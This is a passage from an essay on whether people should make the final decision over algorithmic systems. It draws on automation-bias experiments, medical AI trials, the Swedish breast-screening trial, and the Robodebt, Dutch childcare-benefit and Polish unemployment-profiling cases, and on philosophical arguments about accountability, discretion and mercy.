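Sánchez describes one experiment on wrong suggestions and another on cancers that an AI system had missed. In the first, 27 radiologists rated mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. In the second, ten British readers looked at scans containing the missed cancers. They typically found 71% of these cancers when working alone and 39% when working with the system.

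Both experiments included far more machine errors than radiologists would see at work, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Human advice can cause the same problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by similar amounts whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgement even when they know the algorithm is more accurate. It leads reviewers to override a larger share of correct outputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites findings that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on a system, while being accountable to others for a decision reduces automation bias. An employer can therefore influence how well reviewers perform, and the conditions for meaningful review partly determine whether their overrides help.

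Reviewers may also miss the largest errors. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants could choose estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and knew the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants were also less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors, and tended to make smaller changes when they did.

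The participants had no special knowledge of American schools and never learned how accurate their predictions were, so experienced caseworkers might do better. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary for Oxford Law Blogs, Sele and Chugunova say the results probably depend on the system's reliability and the reviewer's expertise and information. But the finding about uptake supports Ben Green's concern that a human check can make a flawed system easier to adopt.

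A reviewer's average accuracy also doesn't show who benefits from her corrections. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in which people received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. But in the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, such as a prediction that a teacher from an ethnic minority would do badly. A reviewer who behaved this way would correct fewer of the errors that harm minorities, even if her overall accuracy was good.

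This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. The scandal may have made the civil servants more alert to discrimination than usual, or they may be better than the public at setting stereotypes aside.

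### Averages across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, so the analysis comes close to directly testing whether human final decisions reduce errors.

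People working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination performed 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI system, but 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI system alone when the system was more accurate.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. Participants came from the same pool, and the AI system was equally accurate on both.

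| Task | AI alone | People alone | People deciding with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system. For example, someone who knows birds can see when the system has misidentified one, while someone who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one has little basis for deciding when the system is wrong.

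Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. That comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The comparison also probably exaggerates the shortfall a little, because picking the better performer after seeing the results favours whichever was lucky.

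Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may be more promising than having a person check a finished answer, but the analysis can't show that it caused the improvement.

### Current models and the professionals who use them

Several trials with doctors fit the same pattern. In one that Sánchez describes, physicians scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors improved whether the AI system gave its opinion before or after theirs, but did not reliably outperform the system alone.

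*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; later updated with newer models) provides the most informative recent comparison. Its 100 cases are based on real written requests from doctors to specialists. Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked.

The physicians did better when they could use AI, but still scored below leading models working alone. Many barely consulted GPT-5.4. Those who used it exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's answers alone. The physicians therefore knew things that were missing from GPT-5.4's answers, but ignoring its good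 advice lowered their scores more than their own contributions raised them.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap. An automated grader compared each plan with a list of actions that specialists had rated, and counted anything left unsaid as an omission. A busy doctor might not bother to write down that the patient should come back if the symptoms get worse.

The models also made errors that could cause severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, which are harder for a reviewing doctor to catch. The doctor can see a wrong drug dose in the plan and question it, but to notice a missing blood test, they have to work out independently what the plan should contain.

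### When the public has the last word

Patients who consult a chatbot make the final decision about what to do, and they also supply the information it relies on. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well this works by giving 1,298 British adults invented medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache, and asking them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

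Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Much of the accuracy was lost before users made a final decision. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, compared with only 39% of those in users' final answers.

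The participants were describing imagined symptoms, and a person in real pain might describe them more fully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. But the trial shows that a system's accuracy in tests can be a poor predictor of its accuracy in use. A benefits office whose claimants fill in their own forms could have the same problem.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

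The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

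| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI system also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appear between screenings matter most because they are often more aggressive. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes a 12% reduction in these cancers, but the difference could be due to chance, as the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial shows that AI support is unlikely to be much worse than standard screening. It did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

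MASAI supports giving radiologists an AI system, but it did not test whether they improve on the system's own decisions, because no group's scans were read by AI alone. Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still read every scan. There was also no sign that having one radiologist instead of two read low-risk scans did any harm. The division of labour probably helped, because the system decided which scans needed more attention, and the radiologists, who were moderately to highly experienced, could check a highlighted area by looking at it.

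### When errors are independent enough

A doctor can improve on a more accurate machine if the two make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors with the answers of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Most of the models beat the average doctor. Yet when a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor listed it 30% to 38% of the time. Groups that mixed doctors and models did better than groups of only doctors or only models.

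But no human made the final decision in these mixed groups. The doctors and models answered separately, and a formula combined their answers, giving more weight to the more accurate sources. The doctors' answers improved the result, but the study did not test whether a doctor who saw all the answers would choose as well as the formula did. The models were also much weaker than today's, missing the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. Adding a doctor helped the best model least.

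A reviewer whose errors are independent of the machine's still needs to know when to override it. Suppose a machine is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and a doctor in 80%, and that the doctor is no more likely to err on the cases the machine gets wrong than on the others. If she always followed her own opinion, she would override 80% of the machine's wrong outputs and 20% of its right ones. The first rate is four times the second, but it would have to be more than nine times the second to improve accuracy, because the machine is right nine times as often as it is wrong. Accuracy would therefore drop from 90% to 80%.

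If the hospital overrode the machine only when both doctors separately disagreed with it, the hospital would override 64% of the machine's wrong outputs but only 4% of its right ones, a ratio of 16. Accuracy would rise to 92.8%. The hospital would need the second doctor only when the first disagreed with the machine, in about a quarter of cases. Zöller and colleagues mention a similar arrangement as an efficient way to use experts' time.

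The gain depends on the errors being independent. If both doctors always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing. If the machine failed only on cases that both doctors also got wrong, they would never correct it. If the machine were right 99% of the time, even two doctors whose errors were fully independent would reduce accuracy to about 95.7%.

Hospitals can make doctors' errors more independent of the machine's by hiding its output until the doctors have decided. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI system's result. If the system's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional screening. Reviewers can also add independent information, for instance when a doctor examines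 a patient and the system has only the patient's records.

The independent check could also come from another model. Wu and colleagues found that models from different companies could improve on one another's medical advice, provided a strong model gave the final answer, and that these mixed teams did better than one company's model reviewing itself. Zöller and colleagues offer a reason to keep people involved, at least with the older models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a doctor who were both wrong.

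### When the machine is more accurate

Where software is clearly more accurate than the people who review it, accuracy is not a general reason to give people the final decision. It may still be a reason for particular decisions, because errors differ in seriousness and software is less reliable in some cases.

The caseworker in the earlier example catches half of the software's errors but also overrides 10% of its right outputs. Suppose all 1,000 outputs are recommendations to refuse a benefit, and 900 of them are right. Her overrides get money to 50 people who are entitled to it and 90 who are not, so the total number of errors rises by 40. If a wrongful refusal does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a wrongful payment, her overrides still reduce the total harm. An office could then justify having a person decide refusals while software approves claims alone.

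Rare cases can also justify selective review. For example, 950 of the 1,000 claims might be ordinary, with the software getting 99% of them right, while the other 50 are unusual and it gets only 60% right. This time the caseworker overrides 5% of right outputs and still corrects half the errors. Reviewing only the unusual claims would produce eight or nine more correct decisions than using the software alone, while reviewing all 1,000 would produce about 34 fewer.

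Unusual claims are hard to recognise in advance. Software can mistake an insurance payout for undeclared income. Wu and colleagues point out that models can't reliably flag uncertain results, so an office could not safely let the software choose which cases a person reviews. The office could instead set simple rules, such as sending a caseworker every refusal that depends on a single large payment.

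Software can also become less accurate when the people or records it deals with change. A caseworker who caught half the errors and overrode 10% of right outputs would lower accuracy by 4 percentage points if the software was 90% accurate, but raise it by 14 points if the software's accuracy fell to 60%. Human review can therefore protect against such a drop, but it adds errors the rest of the time. On these figures, it would reduce errors overall only if the software's accuracy was down at 60% more than 22% of the time.

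People who see one case at a time may not notice that a model performs poorly. Sánchez describes a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had used the model routinely without recognising how poor it was. Regular tests on a sample of cases with known outcomes would be a cheaper and more reliable way to find such failures than having a person decide every case.

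Manipulation is harder to test for, because someone is trying to hide it. An applicant who discovers which details the software rewards can make it fail on purpose and tell others how to do the same. Models are sensitive even to accidental changes. Every model Wu and colleagues tested did worse when the researchers altered irrelevant details of a case. In a study by Bean and colleagues, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

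If the software is wrong about nearly every manipulated claim, a reviewer can hardly make its decisions on those claims worse. But to improve them, she has to detect the deception herself. If she only reads the same forged payslip the software was given, she will probably miss the forgery too, whereas a call to the employer could expose it.

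## Accountability for decisions in public services

Some supporters of human decisions would want a caseworker to decide benefit claims even if she introduced as many errors as she corrected. They argue that someone must be accountable for how a benefits office uses its power, because the people it serves can't go to a competitor. Since only a person can be accountable, they conclude that a person must make the decisions.

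Someone who is accountable for a decision must explain it, defend it or admit that it was wrong, correct any mistake, and accept the consequences. Software can produce an explanation, but switching it off does not punish anyone.

The person who answers for a decision need not be the person who makes it. A minister answers to parliament for thousands of refusals that she has never seen. A department could automate its refusals and name a director who must answer for every mistake. Those who want a person to decide each case still have to show that this arrangement fails and that theirs works better. Experience in Australia, the Netherlands and Poland gives them only limited support.

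### Blame without control

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. Suppose benefits software learns from old cases that people who frequently move house tend to be overpaid, and stops payments to a woman who has moved three times to escape a violent husband. The programmer didn't write that rule and the office didn't know it existed, so it seems unfair to blame either.

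If a caseworker has to approve each stopped payment, a named person can always be held responsible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish objects that this person may serve as a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, a human operator can take the blame that would otherwise fall on the system and the organisations behind it. A caseworker who had 20 seconds to decide and couldn't see the rule about moving house had hardly more control than the programmer, so her signature only hides the gap in accountability.

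*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had matched him to the wrong person. The companies that made the software and the police chief both blamed the investigators. The chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

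This is also a good reply to Matthias. Even if nobody could have predicted a particular error, somebody chose to use a machine with unpredictable errors, and it is fair to hold that person accountable for the choice.

### Robodebt: a false debt by division

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no machine learning, and its central calculation was simple division. It is nevertheless often cited as a warning about AI.

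Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments depended on that fortnight's earnings. The Department of Human Services took the tax office's figure for each person's yearly income, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If the two didn't match, the system automatically raised a debt, according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing.

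Suppose Mia works full-time for half the year and earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total. She studies for the other half, claims a benefit and correctly reports that she earns nothing. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the department will conclude that it overpaid her by A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total. Her tax record and reports are accurate, and she owes nothing. The mistake comes entirely from assuming that she earned the same amount all year.

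Averaging works for people with steady wages, but people who need benefits don't typically have them. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that it was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The department had compared its files with tax data for years before Robodebt. Staff picked the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and checked each for other evidence before they claimed that anyone owed money. Robodebt dropped this check and left people to disprove the debt themselves. Since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, Mia might have had to find payslips from a café that had closed. If she didn't respond, the department could send debt collectors or take her tax refund.

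The published totals differ because they measure different things. ACS reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. According to The New Daily (2023), the government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each.

### What the inquiry found, and who paid

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", in a passage quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

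The commission recorded that people had taken out loans, used credit cards and drained their pension savings to pay. It also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. This testimony is strong evidence that the scheme seriously harmed particular people, but it can't be used to estimate how many became ill because of a notice.

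Having people decide appeals did not stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, and that several oversight bodies held inquiries while the scheme continued. A tribunal could cancel Mia's debt, but the department could accept that ruling and keep averaging other people's income.

There was also no responsibility gap, since any official could have worked through Mia's example and seen the problem. The commission could trace the scheme to the officials and ministers who proposed, approved and defended it, but this took a great deal of work. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reproduces the commissioner's preface, lists 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 government documents.

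Compensation came slowly. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement, mostly refunds and cancelled debts, with only A$112 million in compensation. Lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new information. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, as SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports. About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than the unlawful debts were worth.

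In September Parliament passed a law to protect the compensation payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government had promised to exempt them from tax and from the income tests for benefits, and expected people to receive them before the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Some will have waited more than ten years. Taxpayers fund all the compensation, so paying it does not hold any official accountable for the scheme.

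### The Dutch officials who checked the files

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials manually checked the applications that a model had scored as most likely to contain mistakes. The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare, used the model from 2013. The model had learned from past applications. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of the scores. The model also used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the country's data protection authority found discriminatory.

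An official can't correct this kind of discrimination by judging each file well. Suppose one in ten parents makes a small mistake, whatever their nationality. If officials check half the foreign parents' files but only one in 20 of the Dutch parents' files, they will catch 50 of every 1,000 foreign parents and five of every 1,000 Dutch ones. Every finding could be correct, and the official who made it would have no reason to suspect the pattern.

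Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and for years the authority treated any shortfall as a reason to reclaim the whole allowance. A mother who received €9,000 and could prove she had paid only €900 of her own €1,000 share might have to repay all €9,000, so an official could ruin her financially even by applying the rule correctly.

Officials also caused some of the worst harm without using the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the allowances of hundreds of families because they used the same childminding agency, without establishing that each family had done anything wrong. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed ministers, lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned in January 2021. By then the affair had affected tens of thousands of parents.

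The officials probably prevented some errors, because a high score did not by itself take away a parent's allowance, and an official who found nothing wrong could clear the file. People inside the authority could also object in ways that software can't. In 2017 one of its legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had treated the agency's families unlawfully and should compensate them. She had the competence and information to judge the case but not the authority to change anything, and her managers set her advice aside.

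### How often Polish advisers disagreed

In Poland, too, advisers could override the software that sorted unemployed people into three groups using a score based on 24 questions. About a third of people ended up in the group with the worst prospects, for whom job centres had almost nothing to offer. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that advisers changed the proposed group in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of advisers had done so at least once. A later estimate of the share of cases changed was higher but still below 4%.

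In 2014 each adviser was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average, and an interview lasted 5.2 minutes. An adviser who wanted to change the result had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, advisers feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The training materials encouraged advisers to step in when a person's attitude did not seem to match the answers given, which was guidance for spotting dishonest answers and of little use for finding errors in the scoring.

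*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) explains weak oversight by policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, as well as individuals' tendency to trust machines. Training advisers about automation bias would not have given them more time or made it safer for them to disagree.

The override rate also understates how much the advisers influenced the results. They asked the questions aloud and chose from a fixed list of answers that the unemployed person couldn't see. The list for a question about obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one adviser ticked "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills instead. Having a human decision-maker did not make these decisions accountable, because choices like these could change a person's score without being recorded as overrides, and there was no procedure for appealing against the result.

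An adviser also could not easily have known when the software was wrong. The ministry had adjusted the scoring to put about 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the other two, and it later changed these targets to 70% and 15%. It had not estimated anyone's chances of finding a job. These were decisions about how to spend a limited budget, and an adviser dealing with one client at a time could not see them or answer for them.

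Other institutions ended the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to obtain the scoring rules. The state audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. It also found that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the group that received the least help. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system used. The government then scrapped the system.

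### Green's review and his alternative

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that staff must be free to use their own judgement, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He doubts that people can provide this oversight, and objects that the policies let agencies adopt bad systems and blame junior staff for the results.

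He uses a ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court to show how circular the reasoning can become. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because he would have received the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and the court's reason for upholding the man's sentence would not apply to those.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which requires an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it in high-stakes decisions. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which requires rigorous tests and public access to its code and data.

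| | Decision needs little individual judgement | Decision needs a lot of individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides all or most cases | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

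If the agency wants staff to work with the algorithm, it must also show that they can. Green suggests testing this first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. After the launch, the agency would monitor overrides. Under this proposal, the Polish ministry would have had to find out whether advisers with five minutes per interview could spot a wrong classification.

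The agency would then publish its report and could not use the system until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green's model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology.

### Comparing it with a rule of human decision

Requiring people to make the final decisions would have made the most difference in Australia. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, staff would have needed at least 20 years to raise debts against 400,000 people. The cost of employing staff can limit the damage from a bad policy, even if the staff never disagree with it. But this works only if the rule requires a real review, because staff with targets for issuing debt notices could otherwise have signed off hundreds of debts a day that were calculated from averaged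 income.

People already made the decisions in the Dutch and Polish cases, so requiring this would have changed little. Green's approach might have helped in all three countries. If the Australian department had compared averaged incomes with the payslips of a few hundred past claimants, it would have discovered the error before sending any letters. Publication would have exposed the Dutch model's use of nationality and the Polish targets for the size of each group.

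However, institutional oversight depends on honest agencies. Government lawyers in Australia advised in 2014 that averaging was unlawful without a change in legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet omitted this advice. An agency could mislead a city council in the same way, so somebody independent would have to check the evidence.

Public approval also does little to protect unpopular groups. In 2013, after news that Bulgarian gangs had defrauded the Dutch allowance system, politicians demanded tougher action against fraud. A majority of voters might well have approved the risk model. Green's outright bans could protect minorities in such cases, but only if the agency and voters can't easily lift them.

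Green may also be too pessimistic about staff. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to show that they ignored middling scores, paid attention to extreme ones and gave reasons when they departed from them. This doesn't show that their decisions were better, but they weren't simply approving whatever the software proposed. Green's own proposal also lacks the kind of evidence he demands of human oversight. The Cambridge ordinance shows that a city can require approval in advance, but not that doing so prevents harm.

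The two approaches can be combined, since Green's concerns whether to use a system at all and a rule of human decision concerns who decides each case once the system is in use. An agency's leaders could answer for the choice of system, its known error rate and the time they give their staff, while a caseworker would answer only for what she could have noticed and changed. This would meet Elish's objection better than requiring a signature would. It would also satisfy the demand that someone answer for the use of public power, even where software decides routine cases alone.

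### Government practice in 2026

Governments have mostly adopted human review and parts of Green's first stage. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes measures in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana that include inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and duties to have a person review decisions. The public can at least learn from an inventory that a system exists, which Polish job seekers often didn't know. None of these measures lets the public reject a system before an agency uses it. Britain's benefits department has published a fairness assessment of its model for advances, but did not need public approval to introduce the model.

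Spatola, a social psychologist, worries that agencies will treat having a reviewer as proof that someone has exercised judgement. In his experiments, people who received direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more, and were then worse at noticing even obvious errors. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long use of a system, and to make sure staff can override it in practice as well as on paper.

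In Australia, other agencies now face pressure because people remember Robodebt. In November 2026 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, confirmed a pause in the tax office's letters about unpaid pension contributions, after reports compared them to Robodebt (Tse, 2026, *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations*). The tax office defended its work and pointed out that it had collected A$2.2 billion in such liabilities. That total does not show how many of the letters were wrong. To find out, the tax office would have to check a random sample of them against employers' payroll records.

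## The claim to be heard by a person

Even if a benefits office used very accurate software and named a director to answer for its mistakes, a claimant might still object that nobody had listened to her. Philosophers and lawyers have defended this objection on three grounds: people deserve consideration from someone who can understand their situation, no rule foresees every case, and only a person can show mercy.

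The complaint that decision-makers don't listen is much older than computers. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) begins with a passage in which Plato compares two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, prescribes without explaining or listening, and hurries off to the next patient. The other treats free people, learns from them, and prescribes nothing without their consent. Both doctors are human, so having a person decide does not guarantee that anyone listens.

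### Respect for the person

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, bases a right to a human decision on dignity. Her argument has three premises:

1. Everyone has a claim to recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are moral agents.
2. When a decision can change someone's life, this respect requires somebody to adopt the decision as their own judgement, aware of what it will mean for that person.
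3. AI cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.

Susienka concludes that people have this right in at least some high-stakes cases, even if AI would always reach the same decision as human experts. Her main examples are judges and doctors, who already have duties to the people they decide about. She would leave the exact limits to public debate.

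Many human decision-makers don't meet the standard Susienka argues for. The Cigna doctors who refused claims in 1.2 seconds can't have considered what each refusal meant for the patient. She also doubts that having a person approve an AI system's output is enough.

She also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, but her claim that probability reveals nothing about an individual case goes too far. A surgeon who tells a patient the odds of surviving an operation is giving useful information. Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that good human judgement often relies on generalisations too.

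### Exceptions and discretion

Aristotle argued that laws, because they are general, sometimes give the wrong result in cases that lawmakers did not foresee. He called the correction equity. Suppose a hardship grant excludes anyone with more than €6,000 in savings. Irene has €7,200, but she needs €3,000 of it for her mother's funeral on Friday. The rule excludes her, even though paying for the funeral will leave her with €4,200, which is under the limit.

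If lawmakers can't foresee every case, and applying a rule to an unforeseen case can be unjust, someone must be able to hear the facts and depart from the rule. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) would require decision-makers to establish that a person is not an exception before applying a data-driven rule to them, and to take more care when the possible harm is greater. Irene could still lose, but the office could not decide against her by assuming she was typical.

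A chatbot could now ask Irene about her savings and understand her answer, so the argument no longer seems to require a human listener. Supporters of human decisions therefore need the further premise that only a person should have the power to set a rule aside.

That power can also be dangerous. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) draw on a theory of freedom in which a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because everything depends on the master's will. An official who can bend the savings rule for Irene can refuse to bend it for an applicant he dislikes, so both have a reason to flatter him. Sparks and Jayaram argue that because software has no will of its own, replacing the official with it can make applicants freer. For this to hold, they say, the public's representatives must control the system, people must be able to contest its decisions, and it must use only factors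 that everyone could accept.

Huq gives an example of discretion going wrong. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too. Huq doubts that the differences rose because judges were tailoring sentences to facts the guidelines didn't cover.

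He also points out that laws often fix in advance which facts count. If the savings rule allows no exceptions, an official who hears about the funeral must also refuse Irene.

### Mercy

Equity corrects a rule that gives the wrong result, while mercy spares someone a result they deserve. In a benefits office, mercy might mean writing off a debt that a woman owes because she would lose her home if she repaid it. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a lecture in which the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez considered why mercy, which legal rules can't fully explain, would be harder to automate than justice.

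Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. A juror can look at a defendant and think that she might have ended up in his place. On this view, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that this shared vulnerability makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

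In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that shared vulnerability matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. The argument from shared vulnerability is also weaker in a benefits office than in a jury room, since an official with a secure job may never expect to need a hardship grant. Some philosophers reject mercy altogether. *Mercy in Context* quotes Jeffrie Murphy calling it "a vice—a product of morally dangerous sentimentality".

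Huq objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it can't support a right. But a prisoner with no right to a pardon can still have a right to ask someone who could grant one. The person hearing the request must have the power to grant it, though. A kind official who had to apply the Dutch rule on childcare allowances could do little for the parents.

### Two refusals for the same reason

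Suppose Irene has no funeral to pay for, and she and another applicant, Tom, each have €7,200 in savings. The rule correctly excludes both. A machine refuses Irene and gives her the limit, the balance it found, the date it checked and how to challenge the result. An official reads Tom's file and sends him a letter that says only "refused".

Irene is better off than Tom in most practical ways. She can check the balance and work out when to apply again, while he can't tell whether the official misread his bank statement or disliked his name. But Tom's case differs from hers in two ways, because he got no explanation and a person made the decision. A third applicant, Clara, has the same savings as Irene and receives the same explanation, but from an official. Comparing Clara with Irene separates what the human decision adds from what the explanation adds.

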